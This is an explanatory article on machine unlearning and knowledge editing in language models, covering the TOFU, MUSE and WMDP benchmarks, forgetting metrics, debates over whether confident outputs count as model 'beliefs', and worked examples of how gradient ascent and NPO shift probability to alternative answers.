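# Model beliefs in language models: using confident outputs as targets for unlearning and editing

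## Answer probabilities, unlearning and editing

A large language model is a program that continues text. In training, it gains knowledge that its developers sometimes want to remove, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, or information that would help someone build a weapon. Unlearning is further training to remove such knowledge without retraining the model from the start. Knowledge editing changes a model so that one stated fact replaces another.

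Unlearning and editing both need a target response, which is text that the model should stop or start producing. A person normally writes it, but some researchers also take targets from the model. They look for answers to which the model assigns high probability, call them the model's "beliefs" (a technical use that does not assume a mind), and use them in training. Their methods and disagreements depend on how a model assigns probability to an answer.

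### The probability of an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

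$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The probabilities always add up to one, so a token can lose probability only if other tokens gain it.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose someone asks a model which language a certain novelist writes in, and consider the answer "She writes in English", with invented numbers:

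| Token | Probability, given what comes before | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| writes | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| in | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| English | 0.80 | −0.22 |

The product is 0.144. Products of many small numbers quickly become hard to work with, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the total log-probability is −1.94, an average of −0.48 per token over four tokens.

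Comparing answers of different lengths requires a correction, such as averaging the log-probability over tokens, because every extra token lowers the total. A twelve-token answer in which each token has probability 0.8 has a total log-probability of −2.68, which is lower than the short answer's, even though the model is more confident per token on average. Its average log-probability is −0.22, which is higher than the short answer's.

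A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so less likely answers sometimes appear. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Raising it makes samples more varied by shifting probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. In the three-token example, the probabilities are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122 at a temperature of 2.

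Greedy decoding outputs the same token whether the model gives it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the answer reveals little about how probable the alternatives were.

### What counts as having forgotten

Unlearning starts with a forget set, the examples whose knowledge the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library for the field, defines the aim as erasing the influence that comes only from the forget set while keeping the model useful for everything else. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the unlearned model must give low probability to both the responses in the forget set and rephrasings of them.

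The one sure way to unlearn the forget set is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this exact unlearning in *MUSE* and consider it too costly to be practical, especially when requests keep arriving. In their example, two people ask for their data to be removed 31 days apart, and European data-protection law gives the developer 30 days for each request, so one retraining cannot cover both. Researchers therefore use cheaper approximations, most of which train the model to make the target response less probable, using gradient ascent or a gentler form of it called negative preference optimization.

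The retrained model is still useful as the standard of comparison. On any test, a successfully unlearned model should score about the same as a model trained without the forget set. That score can be well above zero. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the language model Llama-2-7B on questions about invented authors before the model had been trained on them. Its answers still scored 0.36 for overlap with the correct ones, because part of the wording can be guessed from the question. After training on the authors, it scored 0.98.

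A score far below the retrained model's is a warning sign. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), the methods whose overlap scores fell well below that level mostly produced nonsense. Such a low score can also compromise privacy. Lee and colleagues point out that if a model assigns a passage an abnormally low probability, an outsider can infer that the passage was in the training data and that someone had it removed.

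In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) treat editing as changing a model so that it gives a desired output for an input where its most probable output was wrong or unwanted. The change should carry over to paraphrases of the input and to whatever follows logically from the new fact, but leave unrelated facts alone. In one of their examples, editing the statement that a viper is a vertebrate should affect whether the model says vipers have brains, but not whether it says they are venomous, even though that statement looks similar to the edited one. An editor can thus check whether the model gives the new answer, while someone doing unlearning has to check that the old answer is gone in all its forms.

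### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks, or standard tests, recur throughout this literature. TOFU is the most controlled. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, covering details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all of them (trains an existing model a little further), then tries to remove its knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because the authors are invented, the researcher knows that the model learned about them only from this data. The standard of comparison is also easy to produce, since it is a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned only on the authors who stay. These advantages are surely much of the reason *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field.

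TOFU's drawback is that its setup is artificial. A model learns about each author from 20 short answers in five passes of fine-tuning, and a method that removes such knowledge may fail on a fact that the model learned from many web pages in its original training. Maini and colleagues list this among the limits of their design. They also supply the forget set and the retain set, which someone would have to find in practice.

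MUSE uses real and much longer texts: BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. For the novels, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same stories, so a method has to remove the books without removing everything about their world. MUSE tests whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. It also tests general usefulness and how well methods handle large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. Of the eight methods tested, most reduced both word-for-word recall and knowledge of the content to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

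MUSE is therefore relevant to copyright and privacy claims in a way that TOFU is not. Like TOFU, though, it has the weakness that fine-tuning added the material to the model shortly before the attempt to remove it. It also scores answers to its questions by how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that ordinary models already have. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned four-choice questions from specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions, 3,668 in the final version, cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not too sensitive to publish. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit, and blind guessing gets 25%. Researchers use papers and documents from the hazardous fields as the forget set, not the questions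 themselves. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the benchmark with Wikipedia text as the retain set and MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, to check whether the model is still useful.

Here, retraining a model for comparison would mean repeating the whole original training without the hazardous texts, so the target is chance accuracy instead. The unlearning method that accompanied the benchmark lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points. But MMLU scores dropped heavily in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what the method was removing.

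Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low multiple-choice score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. They add that a model may hold more knowledge than its output logits reveal, so they also trained simple classifiers to look for the right answers in its internal activity. These did only slightly better than chance. The multiple-choice score is also no evidence about how the model might word the same information, because the model picks a letter and writes no sentence.

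### The measures

TOFU's probability measure is the probability of the target response corrected for length, $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where *q* is the question, *a* the answer and |*a*| its number of tokens. This is the exponential of the average log-probability per token. The answer in the table above scores 0.62. ROUGE measures how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with a reference text. Extraction strength measures how little of the target response the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word.

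To compute the truth ratio, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase of the right answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and several false answers on the same pattern ("... is Romance"). They divide the average probability of the false answers by the probability of the true one, all corrected for length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones on average, even if it no longer outputs it. Some later papers report one minus the ratio, so that lower values mean more forgetting. Maini and colleagues then use a statistical test to compare the distribution of the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. They call the resulting p-value forget quality, and a higher value means that the two models are harder to tell apart.

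Utility measures how well the model has kept what it should have kept. On TOFU it is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which are probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. One very low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 and a harmonic mean of 0.30. Utility has to accompany any forgetting score, because a model that produces gibberish gives true and false answers equally low probability and can get an excellent forget quality.

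These measures can disagree. Maini and colleagues describe models whose greedy answer becomes wrong while the probability of the right answer hardly changes, which they call an illusion of forgetting. The right answer can also lose probability but remain the most likely, so the model still outputs it. It helps to combine measures, as Li, Wang and colleagues do by merging four of them into one memorization score, on which higher means more forgotten. The retrained model is again the sensible comparison. With a tenth of the authors to forget, a small Llama model never trained on those authors scored 0.58, against 0.09 for one trained on all of them.

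Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models that had the knowledge and 30 that lacked it, then tested how well each measure could separate the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE scored 0.79, so it is somewhat useful but still puts many models in the wrong group. They also cite work in which paraphrasing the questions was enough to raise the scores of "unlearned" models tenfold.

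### One wording among many

That last result points to a difficulty that underlies everything that follows. The target response is a single wording chosen by a person, but the model can generate other wordings with the same meaning that nobody wrote down.

Li, Wang and colleagues give an example from TOFU in which the target response is that the invented novelist Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning by negative preference optimization, the model still answered the question with "She mainly writes in English," even though the probability of the target response had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE from 1.00 to 0.20, which would suggest that the unlearning had worked.

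Unlearning methods that treat a model's confident answers as carrying its knowledge use those answers in different ways. Some suppress them together with the target response, some train the model on a selection of them, and others use them only to list what the model must forget. The question of how to use confident answers also arises in editing, where the confident answer is the one to replace. Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of whether confident outputs show what a model knows.

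## What it means to call a confident answer a belief

Li, Wang and colleagues apply the word "belief" to likely next tokens and to whole answers. Local beliefs are the *k* most likely next tokens at one position in an answer, with *k* fixed in advance. To find them, the researcher gives the model a question from the forget set and the opening words of the target response. After "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in", the tokens might be "English", "Mandarin" and "Chinese". After "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically", they might be "writes", "publishes" and "composes", which have nothing to do with the language she uses. Local beliefs therefore mix facts with phrasing. They also depend on the target response's opening words, which the model might not have generated itself.

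A global belief is a whole answer that the model itself generates and assigns a high average log-probability. A typical example would be "She mainly writes in English."

Neither definition requires a minimum level of confidence. A model always has *k* most probable tokens, even when it spreads its probability thinly over thousands. For whole answers, the published algorithm draws a fixed number of samples at a chosen temperature and uses all of them. A low temperature favours probable answers, but the algorithm doesn't filter out improbable ones, so it collects "beliefs" even on questions where the model has no settled answer.

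The definitions also leave out most of what the word means in ordinary use. Someone who believes that a novelist writes in English usually has a reason for thinking so, gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and acts on the belief, for instance by not looking for a translation. The belief is wrong if the novelist writes in Mandarin. A model's answer can count as a global belief even if it is false, its probability comes from a common turn of phrase, or the model contradicts it when the question changes.

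### Measuring confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the main ways researchers measure a model's confidence. The simplest is to ask the model, "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and treat a reply of 75% as its confidence. But that number is one random draw among several the model could have produced. Models also learn to imitate how people talk about being sure, so a reported confidence may be imitation with no matching internal state.

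To account for the randomness, a researcher can repeat the question. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 runs, the researcher infers a confidence of about 95%. This measure depends on the decoding settings. At a higher temperature, the most likely answer appears less often, even though the model hasn't changed. Top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold *p*, also affects how often an answer appears. With *p* close to zero, nearly any model will look consistent.

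Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the value developers typically use in training, and a *p* of 1, which excludes nothing. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make an answer's frequency match a degree of belief. Their point about settings also applies to global beliefs, because the researcher's choice of temperature affects which answers the algorithm collects.

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can compute the total or average log-probability of an answer instead of sampling. Each value applies to only one wording, so it can be badly misleading.

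### One meaning in three wordings

Suppose a model has only five possible answers to the question about the novelist's language, with the invented probabilities below, and every word is one token.

| Answer | Probability | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| She writes in Mandarin | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| She writes in English | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Her books are in English | 0.24 | −0.29 |
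| English | 0.22 | −1.51 |
| She writes in French | 0.02 | −0.98 |

Mandarin is the most probable answer, but no answer has a probability above 0.27. The three English answers add up to 0.71, so the model will give English as the answer in some form about seven times out of ten. Averaging over tokens does not solve the problem. It ranks "Her books are in English" first by a narrow margin, but it also ranks "English" below "She writes in French", even though "English" is eleven times more probable.

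Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Over the five wordings it is 1.45, not far below the maximum of 1.61, so the model looks very uncertain. Grouping the answers by meaning gives English a probability of 0.71, Mandarin 0.27 and French 0.02, which lowers the entropy to 0.67, against a maximum of 1.10 for three options.

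Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this idea into a test for unreliable answers. They sample ten answers to a question and group two answers together if each entails the other, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form one group. They check entailment with a language model or a smaller tool built for the purpose. They then use the entropy over the groups to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, entropy over groups scored 0.790 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while entropy over wordings scored 0.691. A version that only counts the samples in each group did about as well, so the method also works on models whose probabilities are not public.

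Grouping answers requires judging which ones mean the same thing. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and classed the model as unsure. Anyone making a model unlearn a private person's date of birth would similarly have to decide whether it must also forget the year alone.

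Low entropy over meanings shows that an answer is stable, but it can still be false. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with such errors. The method is meant for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run, as when a model given the same prompt twice names two different mutations as the target of the drug sotorasib. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable "semantic belief". This use of "belief" is stricter than the one in unlearning, where both answers could count as global beliefs.

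### When a representation is a belief

All these measures assume that the model has something to be confident about. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that carrying information is not enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow has no beliefs about it.

Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake if this is false, but someone who believes it has. On this view, truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

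A pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, does not seem to have states of this kind. The function of its internal states is to help predict the text, and a false but simpler picture of the world would fulfill that function if it led to better predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models in general have no beliefs, even if they contain an accurate model of the world.

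Further training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. The same might hold for a model that receives camera images, or one trained on text chosen because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human feedback may link the states to truth too weakly, because raters can only reward what they believe is true.

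A model that aims at truth should also be coherent, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. This applies to degrees of belief as well. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to both a statement and its negation, although the two values should add up to 1. If the true statement has a value of 1 and the false one a value of 0, the squared distances from those values add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Giving 0.5 to each would lower the sum to 0.50, whichever statement is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is closer to the truth no matter which statements are true.

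The argument does not apply to a model that is only supposed to reproduce its training text, because people contradict each other in writing. It is also hard to apply to a model that has had both kinds of training, because a model that contradicts itself may be failing to aim at truth or may be reproducing its sources faithfully.

TOFU is an awkward case on this account because its questions are about invented writers. The chat models in the experiments may well have beliefs about Paris, but it is hard to see how truth could be the standard for an answer about the books of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of those writers, even though an unlearning method can still train on that answer.

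Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to inferring what happens inside a model from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in many matters because doing so is useful. Training to predict text might produce truth-tracking in a model for the same reason. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, since they allow that a pre-trained model may represent the world correctly. They disagree with Herrmann and Levinstein over whether tracking the truth as a means to something else is enough for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's more permissive answer has a practical advantage, because researchers can look for a representation that tracks truth and guides outputs, whereas what a state is "supposed" to do depends on how they interpret the purpose of training.

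*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that any implicit beliefs a model has would be about statistical correlations between tokens, because training is token prediction from start to finish. A person giving directions to New York University recalls where the station is and which train stops there, while a model computes a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The claim about training is doubtful for models trained on human ratings. Still, the beliefs the argument allows for are close to the local beliefs used in unlearning, since a local belief is a list of the tokens the model ranks as most likely to follow a piece of text.

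### From tokens to statements

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A credence attaches to a proposition, which is what a sentence states, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so deriving a credence from those probabilities requires a rule.

Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adding up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". They then divide by the total for assenting and dissenting:

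$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

The same outputs can yield quite different degrees of belief, depending on the rule used to calculate them. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to other forms of assent, 0.15 to forms of dissent, 0.15 to "probably" and 0.10 to replies that avoid the question. Counting only "Yes" gives 0.50, and counting all assent gives 0.60. Dividing assent by the sum of assent and dissent gives a credence of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

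Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. They argue that "probably" also expresses an attitude to the statement, so there is no good reason for a rule to count "yes" for its meaning but ignore "probably". Hofweber and colleagues' reason for deliberately leaving out hedged answers seems reasonable. They want to check whether a model's hedging matches its credence, which they could not do if the hedges were already part of the measurement.

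A more serious problem is that rewording a question can change the model's answer. A model can give different probabilities in reply to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and Keeling and Street see no principled way to choose between the questions. The formula depends on one fixed question, so it has the same problem. It also measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and would give the wrong result for a model that had learned to lie.

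Keeling and Street conclude that models may plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, which suggests that the activity contains information about truth. But the classifiers would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with truth. Even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them.

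They also think that most researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally. Many of those researchers want models to be honest, which requires a model's outputs to match some internal state. Unlearning has a different purpose. Li, Wang and colleagues use "beliefs" to choose what to suppress, and their training objective does not depend on taking the word literally.

### Testing the definition

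Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards for a belief-like representation and apply them to a model's internal activity, because the model's behaviour offers limited evidence. An economist can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but this doesn't work on a model because it cannot collect winnings. Researchers can, however, read and alter everything inside a model. A representation can meet each standard to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief.

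Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. A capable model's confident answers will often meet this standard, although the unlearning definition also counts confident false answers as beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested classifiers that other researchers had trained to read truth from a model's internal activity. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The classifiers had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. High probability can also coincide with truth for the wrong reason, for instance because a phrase is common.

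Coherence includes logical consistency and giving the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing. A global belief is defined as one string of words in reply to one prompt, so the definition does not meet this standard. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent answers would help, but the result could still change with the wording of the question.

The third standard, uniformity, requires one way of reading off beliefs to work across subjects. The definition does well in a shallow sense, because a researcher computes log-probabilities the same way for novelists and for viruses. But Herrmann and Levinstein mean a consistent internal marker of truth, and log-probability also reflects fluency, length and how common a phrase is. Current models may lack such a marker. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the internal pattern that separated true from false differed between plain and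 negated statements about cities, though they call this weak evidence.

Finally, the model has to use the representation to produce its output. If it represents umbrellas as keeping people dry, it should recommend an umbrella over a newspaper on a rainy day. If a researcher alters that representation to mark the statement as false, the advice should get worse. In the novelist example, a comparable check would be whether a model that answers "English" also answers that English readers need no translation. The unlearning definition depends only on the answer, so it cannot distinguish a fact that the model uses elsewhere from an isolated phrase.

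Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask how well a belief inferred from a model predicts its outputs. They find that describing highly capable models as holding beliefs is useful, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable. If so, the case for attributing beliefs may be weaker for the models in unlearning experiments. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues used small models on TOFU, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model).

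It is also unclear whose belief a confident answer would be. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which pre-training teaches a model many personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", with its own goals, beliefs and values. On that account, the answer to an ordinary question would express the Assistant's belief. The model might confidently give a different answer if a prompt evoked another persona, so a list of beliefs collected from ordinary prompts could be incomplete.

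### What the methods need

Unlearning methods do not need to assume that a confident output is a belief. BS-T and BS-S, which suppress the model's likely tokens and likely whole answers along with the target response, rely only on the weaker claim that such outputs are a useful training signal. That is true if the outputs often contain the information to be removed, and if suppressing them makes the model less likely to express it in different words. Keeling and Street similarly argue that a developer who only wants confidence scores to match how often the model is right does not need them to reflect real credences.

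The weaker claim can still be false. In the example with five answers, about a quarter of the samples would be "She writes in Mandarin". Suppressing that answer would remove nothing anyone wanted removed and might damage something else. Words such as "writes" and "in" are also highly probable at many positions, and they carry no information about the author. Only experiments can show whether using these targets does more good than harm.

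Concluding that a model has forgotten something takes more evidence than choosing a training target. Li, Wang and colleagues describe their approach as "erasing both local and global traces of knowledge". Lower probabilities for the tokens and answers they suppressed show that the model has become unlikely to produce them in reply to the prompts tested, but it may still have knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs.

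Editing is also more demanding. Hofweber and colleagues regard an edit as a change imposed from outside, not as reasoning by the model, but they hold that if coherence norms apply to a model at all, they still apply after the edit. Whether or not the model has beliefs, the editor has a practical reason to care about coherence, because an edit is supposed to carry over to paraphrases and related facts.

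## Why suppressing one answer raises similar ones

After unlearning by negative preference optimization (NPO), a model that had almost stopped producing the target response about Hsiao Yun-Hwa still answered, "She mainly writes in English." This happens partly because probabilities add up to one, so other answers gain the probability that the target response loses. It is harder to establish which answers gain it, and why they should mean the same thing as the target response.

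### The two training objectives

Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a question in the forget set $D_f$, and *y* for the target response. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the forget set. Ordinary training minimizes the negative of the same quantity, so GA reverses ordinary training.

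This objective has no lowest value. A response with a probability of one in a thousand contributes −6.9 and one with a probability of one in a million contributes −13.8, so training can keep lowering the total long after the response has effectively disappeared. Li and colleagues give an example of the resulting damage. After GA, their model answered a question about the professions of an invented author's parents, a mechanic and a florist, by repeating the word "always". It did the same when they asked which city the Acropolis is in. Its probability, ROUGE and truth ratio scores were all zero, which on the first question would look like perfect forgetting. A common precaution is to add ordinary training on the retain set, but Li and colleagues cite findings that the GA term tends to dominate the combination.

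NPO, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the model with its earlier self:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The new symbols are $\theta_0$, the parameters before unlearning, and $\beta$, a positive number that the researcher chooses. Call the fraction *r*. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the model suppresses the response. Differentiating the objective shows that each example contributes the same gradient as in GA, multiplied by a weight:

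$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the weight starts at 1 and drops to 0.18 when the response has become a hundred times less probable, and to 0.02 when it has become ten thousand times less probable. NPO therefore makes smaller updates on responses the model has already suppressed, and its objective cannot fall below zero. But the weight only scales each example's gradient, and nothing in NPO steers the freed probability towards harmless answers.

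### One step on four tokens

The effect is easiest to see at a single position in an answer. Suppose that after "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in" the model has only four possible next tokens, with the invented probabilities 0.70 for "English", 0.20 for "Mandarin", 0.06 for "Cantonese" and 0.04 for "French". The target token *y* is "English". Its log-probability is

$$\log \pi_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

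where $z_j$ is the logit of token *j*. Raising the target's own logit by a small amount raises this quantity at a rate of $1 - \pi_y$. Raising the logit of any other token *i* lowers it at a rate of $\pi_i$. GA wants the log-probability to fall, so it moves every logit the opposite way:

$$\Delta z = \eta\,(\pi - e_y)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, $\pi$ is the list of current probabilities, and $e_y$ is a list with 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. With $\eta$ = 1, which is far larger than researchers use but makes the changes visible, one step gives:

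| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.597 |
| Mandarin | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.281 |
| Cantonese | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.073 |
| French | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.048 |

"Mandarin" gains most because each alternative's logit rises by that token's own probability. "Mandarin" was initially 3.3 times as probable as "Cantonese" and is now 3.8 times as probable. The next step starts from these more unequal probabilities, so the gap grows faster.

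GA also pushes the target down harder as its probability drops. The target's logit falls by $1 - \pi_y$, which is 0.30 when "English" has a probability of 0.70 and 0.99 when it has a probability of 0.01. GA therefore pushes hardest on tokens that need little further suppression, a problem NPO's weight is meant to fix.

### Two accounts of where the probability goes

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, describe the shift differently. They assume that GA mainly lowers the target's logit and leaves the gaps between the other logits as they were. The alternatives then keep their proportions and share the freed probability accordingly. If the target's probability goes from $p_t$ to zero, an alternative with probability $p_s$ ends up with

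$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

In the example, "Mandarin" would end at 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Both accounts agree that the likeliest alternative gains the most. They differ greatly on how much, as five GA steps show:

| Token | Start | After five GA steps | Shared in proportion, same target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Mandarin | 0.20 | 0.919 | 0.655 |
| Cantonese | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.197 |
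| French | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.131 |

Under GA, the probabilities of "Cantonese" and "French" rise at first and then fall below their starting values. The model also ends up more certain than before unlearning, with entropy falling from 0.87 to 0.37. Sharing the suppressed answer's lost probability proportionally among the other answers would raise entropy slightly, to 0.93.

Zhai and colleagues' formula differs from the exact update only because it assumes that the gaps between the alternatives' logits stay fixed. Following the gradient of their objective changes those gaps, because it raises a likely alternative's logit more than an unlikely one's. The formula is a fair approximation over a few steps when every alternative is improbable, since the logits then rise by similarly tiny amounts. Over a long run, it understates how much one answer can come to dominate. If anything, the exact update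 strengthens their main argument that suppressing the target need not make the model uncertain.

A formula for small steps shows when an alternative loses. The change in a token's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For any token *i* other than the target, this comes to

$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \eta\,\Big(\pi_i + \pi_y - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big)$$

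The squared probabilities in the starting distribution add up to 0.535. The target, "English", has probability 0.70, so the bracket is positive for every alternative and all of them gain. If "English" instead has only 0.04, with "Mandarin" at 0.70, "Cantonese" at 0.20 and "French" at 0.06, the squares still add up to 0.535, but an alternative now needs a probability above 0.495 to gain. One step with $\eta$ = 1 raises "Mandarin" from 0.70 to 0.81, while "Cantonese" drops to 0.14 and "French" to 0.04. "English" could give up at most 0.04, so most of the 0.11 that "Mandarin" gained came from "Cantonese" and "French", which the step was not meant to suppress.

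Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, training against one label lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. They also describe a general tendency for likely labels to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and for the effect to be stronger when the distribution already has a sharp peak or the suppressed label was already improbable.

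### From four tokens to a whole model

In the example, training could move each logit freely. A real model's logits all depend on the same parameters, so a change made for one question affects the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland separate the effect of one small training step into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G$$

The step trains the model on an example $x_u$, and the formula gives the resulting change in log-probabilities on some other example $x_o$.

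*G*, the direct push, is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits on $x_u$. For ordinary training it is $\pi - e_y$, which the minus sign turns into a push towards the target. For GA it is $e_y - \pi$. Li and colleagues' theorem gives $\pi - e_y$ for GA and keeps the minus sign, which as written describes ordinary training, so anyone working from their paper needs to reverse the sign.

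*K* measures how similarly the network's logits on $x_o$ and $x_u$ depend on its parameters. It is the product of the gradients of the two sets of logits with respect to those parameters. When *K* is large, training on one example carries over to the other. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with handwritten digits. Training a network on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

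*A* is the softmax factor. It takes changes in logits and subtracts their weighted average to give changes in log-probability, as in the formula for small steps above.

*K* and *A* can have opposite effects on a paraphrase of the target response. The network presumably processes the two responses similarly, so lowering the target's probability also pushes the paraphrase's probability down. But if the paraphrase was already likely, the softmax pushes its probability up. The mathematics doesn't determine which effect is larger.

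The decomposition holds for small steps. To add up many of them, Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable during training, which they check in experiments on digits and on language models. The analysis also takes the text as fixed, so the model predicts each token from the preceding words of the given answer rather than from words it generated. The proof about the most likely alternative covers a single prediction, and they say the effect can become more complicated for whole answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a simplified model from the analysis of squeezing to derive a score that can identify harmful tokens before the update.

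### Evidence from preference training

Ren and Sutherland developed this account for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. NPO adapts the part of DPO that applies to the rejected answer.

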